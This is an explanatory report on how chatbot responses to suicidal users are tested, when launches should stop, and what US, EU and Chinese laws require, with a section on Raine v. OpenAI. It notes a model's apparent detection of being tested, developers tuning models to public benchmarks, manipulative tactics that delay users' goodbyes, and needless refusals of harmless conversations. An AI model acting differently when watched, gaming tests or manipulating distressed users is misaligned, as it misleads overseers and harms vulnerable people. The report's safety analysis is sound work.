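OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handles difficult requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, refuses fewer harmless ones and applies its limits for under-18s more consistently. In a September revision to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warned of its alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It also found signs in those tests that the model could detect when it was being tested. Crisis tests have the same weakness, since a model may easily recognise that an emergency is scripted.

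### How scores can mislead

Automated judges miss harmful behaviour. In Bentley and colleagues' study, four judges matched 77% to 85% of the ratings in which clinicians marked behaviour as potentially harmful. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on 100 clinician-written conversations. The judge flagged every user who showed signs of self-harm but only 74% of the conversations in which the AI responded badly to them, so judging a reply seems to be harder than detecting that a user is at risk.

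These errors can hide real progress. Suppose that a judge catches 80% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If a model's true rate of harm is *p*, the judge will report

0.80*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)

A model that harms 2% of users would score 6.5%, and one that harms 1% would score about 5.8%, so halving the harm rate lowers the score only slightly. Clinicians should therefore read a sample of both flagged and unflagged conversations so that the company can estimate the judge's errors and correct for them.

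Clinicians are also an imperfect standard. Those who checked VERA-MH mostly agreed with one another, but their most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". In DistressBench, clinicians' agreement about which turn of a conversation had gone wrong was barely better than chance, and Rein and colleagues dropped that analysis.

The simulated users have limits too. Clinicians found VERA-MH's users mostly realistic as people with mental health problems, but less realistic in how they wrote. The users' openness about suicidal thoughts matched the intended level in only 36.5% of ratings, which matters because people who say the least about such thoughts are the hardest to detect. No teenagers checked the simulated teenagers in SAFE-Teen, and all three tests are in English.

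Tests that count only missed risks reward chatbots that treat everyone as an emergency. VERA-MH does penalise false alarms, but it rates them "suboptimal", while a missed risk has "high potential for harm". That ranking makes sense for a single conversation. However, only 10 of the 100 fictional users are at no risk, which gives 20 conversations. A chatbot that mistook 5% of harmless conversations for crises would get through all 20 without a false alarm more than a third of the time, since

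0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

Most users of a general-purpose chatbot are not in crisis, so safeguards that mistake harmless conversations for dangerous ones would affect tens of millions of people. A balanced test needs hundreds of harmless conversations that resemble dangerous ones, such as a nurse asking about overdoses or a widower rehoming a dog.

A company can also train its model to pass a safety test. Anyone can read VERA-MH's questions and user profiles, and Belli and colleagues warn that a developer could tune a model to them or report only its best run. Rein and colleagues keep half of their conversations private for this reason.

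### From scores to outcomes

To show that a benchmark predicts outcomes, researchers would have to follow real people who used chatbots with different scores and find that users of the higher-scoring chatbots did better. Rein and colleagues say they do not claim this link for DistressBench.

Clinical trials follow real people, and some have found benefits. Szoke and colleagues cite preliminary randomised trials in which generative therapy chatbots significantly reduced symptoms. In the 2025 trial of Therabot, for example, 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder received either the chatbot or a place on a waiting list, and those with the chatbot improved more over four weeks. Because the trial compared the chatbot only with a waiting list, it cannot show whether the chatbot was better than some other form of attention. Such trials also tend to leave out people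 at acute or high risk.

Harm can also go undetected in trials. Olisaeloka and colleagues found that few of the studies they reviewed systematically monitored adverse events. If nobody asks participants whether a conversation made them feel worse, researchers can report an average improvement without noticing that some participants deteriorated.

A proper outcome study would enroll consenting people with suicidal thoughts and keep clinicians on call. It would randomly assign each participant to one of two designs that experts consider acceptable, such as different ways of responding when someone declines a crisis line. Researchers would then record whether participants contacted anyone, how they felt the next day, and whether they hurt themselves or needed emergency care in the following months. Researchers would need health records as well as surveys, because the people who stop replying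 may be the ones who got worse.

The study would also have to be large. Suppose 1% of participants attempt suicide within the study period, and the better design reduces this to 0.8%. Researchers would need about 35,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If they instead measured whether people contacted someone, and the share rose from 30% to 33%, about 3,800 per group would be enough. A small app could not recruit 70,000 people at risk, but OpenAI could, since that is about 4% of the 1.8 million people who may show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week.

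### What should stop a launch

There is no accepted score at which a chatbot is safe to release. Spring Health's *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation* (2026) states that the field lacks a common definition of "safe enough". Each company therefore has to set its own limits and should publish them before testing.

Some failures should stop a launch even if they happen only once. If a clinician confirms that a chatbot gave a suicidal user lethal instructions, encouraged an attempt or withheld emergency information from someone who had already hurt themselves, the company should find the cause and test again. These replies help almost nobody, so users lose little if the launch is delayed.

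Small crisis tests, like small A/B tests, can miss rare harms. If VERA-MH's 200 conversations contain no harmful reply, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. Among 1.8 million people a week, that would be 27,000 people. To lower the upper limit to 0.1%, a company would need about 3,000 conversations without a failure. At VERA-MH's prices, these would cost around $3,300, a trivial amount for a large developer. The developer should, however, write new user profiles instead of reusing the same 100.

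For less serious failures, such as replies that deepen dependence or needless refusals, the company can compare the new version's guardrail metrics with those of the version already in use. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to explain or fix GPT-5.1's lower scores before releasing it. A company should also delay release if it has tested only the bare model, or has not tested the version that teenagers will get.

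A named clinical safety lead who can read the failed conversations should hold the veto. The chief executive may still need the power to overrule that person, for instance when the old model has a worse fault, but should have to do so in writing, with reasons that the board will see.

Deployers need their own veto over model updates, because a developer can change the model in a product that has already passed its tests. Deployers can keep the old version until they have tested the new one. Customers have some power too, and Spring Health wants employers and health plans to require the companies they buy from to use its test, VERA-MH. Spring Health stands to gain influence if VERA-MH becomes the standard, so buyers should ask for an independent tester and more than one test.

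### When to withdraw a product

Unlike stopping a launch, withdrawing a product takes away something users may already rely on. If an earlier version was safer, rolling back to it is usually better than withdrawing the product. Three cases show what happens when a company withdraws a product entirely.

An early version of Tessa, the eating disorder chatbot, gave prewritten replies. In a randomised trial, it reduced concerns about weight and shape among women who were at high risk of an eating disorder but did not yet have one. The company that ran Tessa later added generative AI, and in 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association took the chatbot down because it had given weight-loss advice. The trial could not have predicted this advice because it tested a different product on people who were less ill. Taking Tessa down was right, but the association was also closing its human helpline,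 so people lost both at almost the same time. The association should have kept the helpline open until it knew the replacement was safe.

Joe Braidwood closed Yara AI, the small therapy chatbot he co-founded, in November 2025 after concluding that AI could help with everyday stress but became dangerous when someone in crisis turned to it. A start-up that cannot reliably tell these users apart, or pay clinicians to respond, has good reason to stop. But people who used Yara for ordinary stress lost it too, and some may have moved to general-purpose chatbots that weren't designed to help with it. Whether the closure made people safer overall depends on where they went instead, which a company could find out by asking them.

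Character.AI made a narrower change. In October 2025, after lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. It limited their chat to two hours a day until then and kept other features, such as making stories. Later tests by Liao and colleagues support the decision, since they found Character.AI's characters among the most harmful products. SAFE-Teen offers only limited support for a milder remedy. A simple prompt greatly reduced failures on emotional dependence but left failures on indirect suicide risk unchanged, and the researchers tested general models, not characters that users had known for months.

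Some of those teenagers lost what felt like a friend, and some had probably told it things they had told nobody else. In the month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues, people's attachment grew most when they were about to lose daily access, so the last weeks before a withdrawal may be risky. During those weeks, a company can let users save their conversations, tell them they did nothing wrong, and help each of them choose a person to talk to. It should keep its crisis detection and human reviewers working until the last conversation ends.

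## What the law requires

Until late 2025, few American laws addressed how a chatbot should treat a suicidal user. Companies chose their own safeguards, and anyone who thought those safeguards were inadequate had to rely on general law, such as negligence. A dozen states have now passed laws on companion chatbots. Their main requirement is modest: the company must notice that a user may be suicidal and refer them to a crisis line.

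### Four state laws

The table compares four of these laws: New York State Legislature's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) and Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026). Under all four, an operator (the company that makes the chatbot available) may not offer a companion chatbot without a crisis protocol. The California column shows the law as enacted, before a 2026 amendment to its protocol section.

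| | New York | California | Washington | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Detection | Reasonable efforts | Evidence-based measurement | Reasonable methods, covering eating disorders too | Evidence-based methods |
| Response | Referral to a crisis service | Referral; no suicide or self-harm content | Referral; nothing that encourages or describes self-harm | Referral to 988; more help if the thoughts continue |
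| Disclosure | None | Protocol online; yearly report to the state from July 2027 | Protocol and number of referrals online | Protocol and yearly number of referrals online |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Injured people | Attorney general and injured people | Injured people |
| Money at stake | Up to $15,000 a day | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Actual damages, which a court can treble within a $25,000 cap | As in California |

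The laws differ most in which products they cover. California's and Washington's laws define coverage by capability, and apply to chatbots that give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. That describes ChatGPT as well as Replika. OPB's *Washington passes new AI laws to crack down on misinformation, protect minors* (2026) reports that Washington's law applies to ChatGPT and Claude.

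Oregon's law covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering earlier sessions, keeping up a personal dialogue and asking unprompted questions about emotions. New York's definition is similar, and it exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot could try to claim that exemption.

Because Oregon's definition requires all three features, a company might avoid being covered by the law by stopping its chatbot from asking unprompted emotional questions. The chatbot would then stop checking on a user who had mentioned suicide and then changed the subject.

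Enforcement may be weaker than the penalties suggest. A year of continuous violation in New York would cost at most about $5.5 million, which goes to a suicide prevention fund. In California and Oregon, a person must show that the violation injured them. Someone who never saw a crisis number would have to prove that its absence harmed them, which is difficult when nobody knows how many people such numbers help.

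### Limits on manipulative engagement

Washington and Oregon go further than California's 2025 law by restricting how a chatbot may hold a young person's attention. In Washington, the limits apply when the operator aims the chatbot at minors or knows that the user is under 18. In Oregon, the operator only needs to have reason to believe that the user is a minor for the limits to apply.

| Practice | Washington | Oregon |
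|---|---|---|
| Showing distress or loneliness, or using guilt, when the user wants to leave | Restricted | Restricted |
| Praise or rewards meant to prolong use | Restricted | Restricted |
| Simulating romance | Restricted | Restricted |
| Prompting the user to return for emotional support | Restricted | Not named |
| Encouraging isolation or exclusive reliance on the chatbot | Restricted | Not named |
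| Encouraging secrecy from parents or other trusted adults | Restricted | Not named |
| Discouraging breaks | Restricted | Not named |
| Presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship | Restricted | Not named |

Operators have to take "reasonable measures" against these practices, so a single bad reply does not necessarily break the law.

In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, the tactic that best delayed goodbyes was a hint that the chatbot still had something to say. This tactic doesn't involve guilt or loneliness, so Oregon's rule on goodbyes doesn't clearly cover it. Washington's rule might, because the techniques it lists are only examples of those that prolong an emotional relationship.

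Sales offers made after a user discloses suicidal thoughts may also fall outside the law. Washington's rule covers purchases presented as necessary to maintain the relationship, whereas CHAI's chatbot offered a paid tier for discussing suicidal thoughts further. Neither state's limits protect adults, so an 18-year-old in crisis will be entitled to a referral in both states, but the limits won't stop the chatbot from begging them not to log off.

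Washington's rule could also block useful follow-up messages. The Jed Foundation wants chatbots to send young people a caring message one to three days after a crisis, but an operator might worry that this counts as prompting them to return for emotional support. The operator could reduce that risk by asking in the message whether the person has reached someone, without inviting them back to chat.

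### Twelve states and little from Congress

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), from the law firm DLA Piper, lists twelve states with companion chatbot laws as of 1 September 2026, including Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Rhode Island. Only the laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force by that date, and the rest take effect in 2027. All twelve require operators to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require a plan for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis.

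At least eight states have separate laws on chatbots that offer, or appear to offer, mental health care. Many more proposals are pending or have failed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 states this year.

California and New York have each since passed a second law. California's SB 1119, signed on 10 September, is named after Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents sued OpenAI over his death. According to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026), the law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Operators must also assess the risks to children and undergo an independent audit.

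OpenAI supported SB 1119. *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier. That bill would have kept chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations. Industry support is a reason to read a law's exemptions, though it does not make the law weak. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write safety rules that leave out some of their key products.

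New York's second law, signed on 28 October, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and bans a dozen "unsafe" features for minors. The bill's amended Senate print, New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026), covers almost any chatbot that holds an ongoing conversation. One ban, on optimising engagement in ways that "supersede" a chatbot's safety guardrails, comes close to making the priority of harm avoidance a legal requirement. Other bans cover flattery, encouraging secrecy and promoting disordered eating. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

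Under that text, an operator can offer the banned features only to people it has verified are adults, and a user's claim to be over 18 is not enough. At least one verification method must either work without government ID or keep the user anonymous to the operator. That should help adults who confide in a chatbot because they fear being identified.

Congress has done little. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that governors acknowledge the federal government has wider powers to act, while President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and protect children, but the order set no rules.

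### Europe and China

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system distorts a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator does not have to prove that the company intended this. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

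Unlike the American limits on engagement, the ban covers adults, but it is not well suited to protecting people in distress. A person with a long-term mental illness may count as disabled, but someone who has been desperate for a week since a divorce probably does not. A separate ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques protects everyone. The threshold of significant harm is also high. Guilt-tripping a user into staying a minute longer would be unlikely to meet it unless it formed part of something worse. The article also doesn't specify what a company must do when a user mentions suicide.

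China's internet regulator was far more specific in its December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI services. If a user explicitly spoke of carrying out suicide or self-harm, the draft would have required a human to take over the conversation and the provider to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Providers would have collected those contacts from children and older people at registration. The draft also barred companies from designing services to replace social contact or make users dependent.

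That was a draft, and final rules do not have to keep such a demanding clause. Complying with it at ChatGPT's scale would take thousands of full-time staff, and requiring contact with a guardian could stop some people from confiding.

### Product liability, negligence and consumer protection

American lawsuits against chatbot companies mostly rely on three kinds of claim:

- **Product liability:** the product had a defective design or lacked an adequate warning, and this caused the harm. Under strict liability, the family does not have to prove that the company was careless.
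- **Negligence:** the company owed the user reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused the harm.
- **Consumer protection:** the company treated customers unfairly or deceived them. States can usually bring these claims without proving that the product caused a particular death.

Causation is the hardest part of the first two claims. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one party responsible for another person's suicide, and many people who die were at risk long before they used a chatbot. Families also must show that a chatbot is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claims against Character.AI go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to her son's death.

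### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. They make all three kinds of claim. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help write a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety testing.

In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that he had suicidal thoughts well before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot directed him to help more than 100 times, and that he broke its terms of use by getting around its safeguards and using it without a parent's consent. Neither side's account is a court finding.

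The dispute over those referrals matters well beyond this case. If OpenAI's count is right, ChatGPT did many times over what most of the state laws require after a user mentions suicide. The Raines' case is that the same chatbot was causing harm between referrals, and a law that requires only a referral would not address that. (California's law also requires a protocol against producing suicide content.)

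The Raines later added a claim that in 2024 OpenAI replaced an instruction for ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm with one to continue them. Critics of abrupt refusals also recommend continuing, with safeguards. If a court blamed OpenAI for letting ChatGPT continue at all, rather than for what it wrote, other companies would have good reason to return to a fixed refusal, which is the wrong approach.

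### Other suits

Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in California in November 2025. Four concerned deaths by suicide, and the others concerned people who said that ChatGPT had reinforced their delusions or caused other psychological harm. California has since coordinated suits against the company so that one judge can handle the questions they share.

States have also begun to sue. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that it put children at risk. By then the company had ended open-ended chat for users under 18. Florida has sued OpenAI, and eight more states did so on 14 October 2026. Levy reports that the eight allege OpenAI broke consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults.

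The state lawsuits could change products more than the private lawsuits, even if they never establish why anyone died, because a state can ask a court to order changes that apply to all its residents. A settlement with one family can leave the design unchanged.

### Whether mandatory referral improves care

A duty to refer users to outside help will change little at the largest companies, whose models already recommend it in almost every first reply. It could matter a great deal for companion apps. Liao and colleagues found that these apps gave a crisis referral in fewer than one in five conversations where the user had an explicit plan.

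The greater danger is that companies will do only what the law requires. An operator could satisfy New York's first law with a classifier and a banner that never changes. Of the four laws, only Oregon's may require more than repeating a phone number, because the operator must use clinical expertise to decide what happens when suicidal thoughts continue after a referral. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) points out that Oregon does not define this "additional intervention". Little clinical evidence is available to guide a definition, but the vague wording allows a chatbot to ask what is discouraging the person from seeking help.

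The wording of California's reporting requirement could make care worse. Operators will have to report their protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions". Read literally, that would rule out asking someone whether they are thinking about suicide. The legislators probably meant to stop encouragement and instructions, and Washington's law is worded more precisely to do that. A cautious company lawyer might still choose the literal reading. LegiScan's summary of the new law, *CA SB1119* (2026), lists changes to the section on crisis protocols but not to the reporting section.

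The reports will show little about care, because the only number they must contain is a count of referrals. In the earlier example of a million users, adding a second check cut the flags from 11,335 to 2,282, but the number of flagged people who were at risk fell only from 1,350 to 1,283. The company would report 80% fewer referrals while still flagging 95% of the at-risk people it had flagged before, and a reader could easily conclude that it had stopped caring about suicidal users. States could instead ask for the share of flags that clinicians confirm, and for a sample survey of whether people contacted anyone.

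### Where the duties conflict

New York's two laws may conflict when the user is a minor. The first requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts. The Senate print of the second bans questions about emotions, except in direct response to the user. It also bans any use of health information that the user disclosed in an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago. It expressly leaves the first law in place.

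Suppose a 16-year-old in Buffalo tells a chatbot on Monday that she has a plan to kill herself. On Tuesday she opens a new chat and asks about pain relief. OpenAI designed its safety summaries for this kind of case, but using one here appears to break the second law. In Oregon, an operator may need the same information from earlier chats to recognise that a user is still having suicidal thoughts after a referral. New York's attorney general can write rules under the second law, and an exception for preventing imminent harm would remove most of the problem.

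California's duty to alert parents could endanger a child whose parent is violent. Because operators need to identify a parent before they can send an alert, the duty may also lead companies to require teenagers to link their accounts to a parent's, which could drive some of them elsewhere.

Connecticut's law could lead companies to stop helping minors in distress. As Tobey and colleagues describe it, a company may not offer a companion chatbot to minors if it can reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. These include offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions. Almost any capable model could help a teenager through a panic attack, so a company might comply by shutting teenagers out or by making its chatbot change the subject.

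### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it follows an agreed standard. Kaveladze and colleagues suggest one for developers who can show that their product follows design guidelines for crises. None of the four state laws contains one, and California's and Oregon's explicitly preserve operators' duties under other laws. A company that does more than the minimum therefore gets no protection for doing so, and everything its chatbot writes to a suicidal user could become evidence.

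A broad safe harbour would be premature. There is no agreed standard of safety, so protecting companies that follow a particular script might discourage them from finding a better one. It would also make it harder for families to sue, and lawsuits are one of the few ways to make a company's internal documents public.

A narrower version would be easier to defend. It could protect a company from claims that its chatbot should have refused to talk, as long as the chatbot asked about safety and offered human help. It would not cover replies that gave lethal instructions or encouraged suicide. A company would qualify only if independent auditors had read its conversations and it published how users fared. The protection would expire after two or three years unless the evidence supported renewing it.

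Legislators could start by protecting research. A company that runs a randomised comparison of two acceptable crisis responses risks being sued over whichever group does worse. The law could protect the choice to compare them if an ethics board approved the study, clinicians were on call, and the company published the results, even embarrassing ones.
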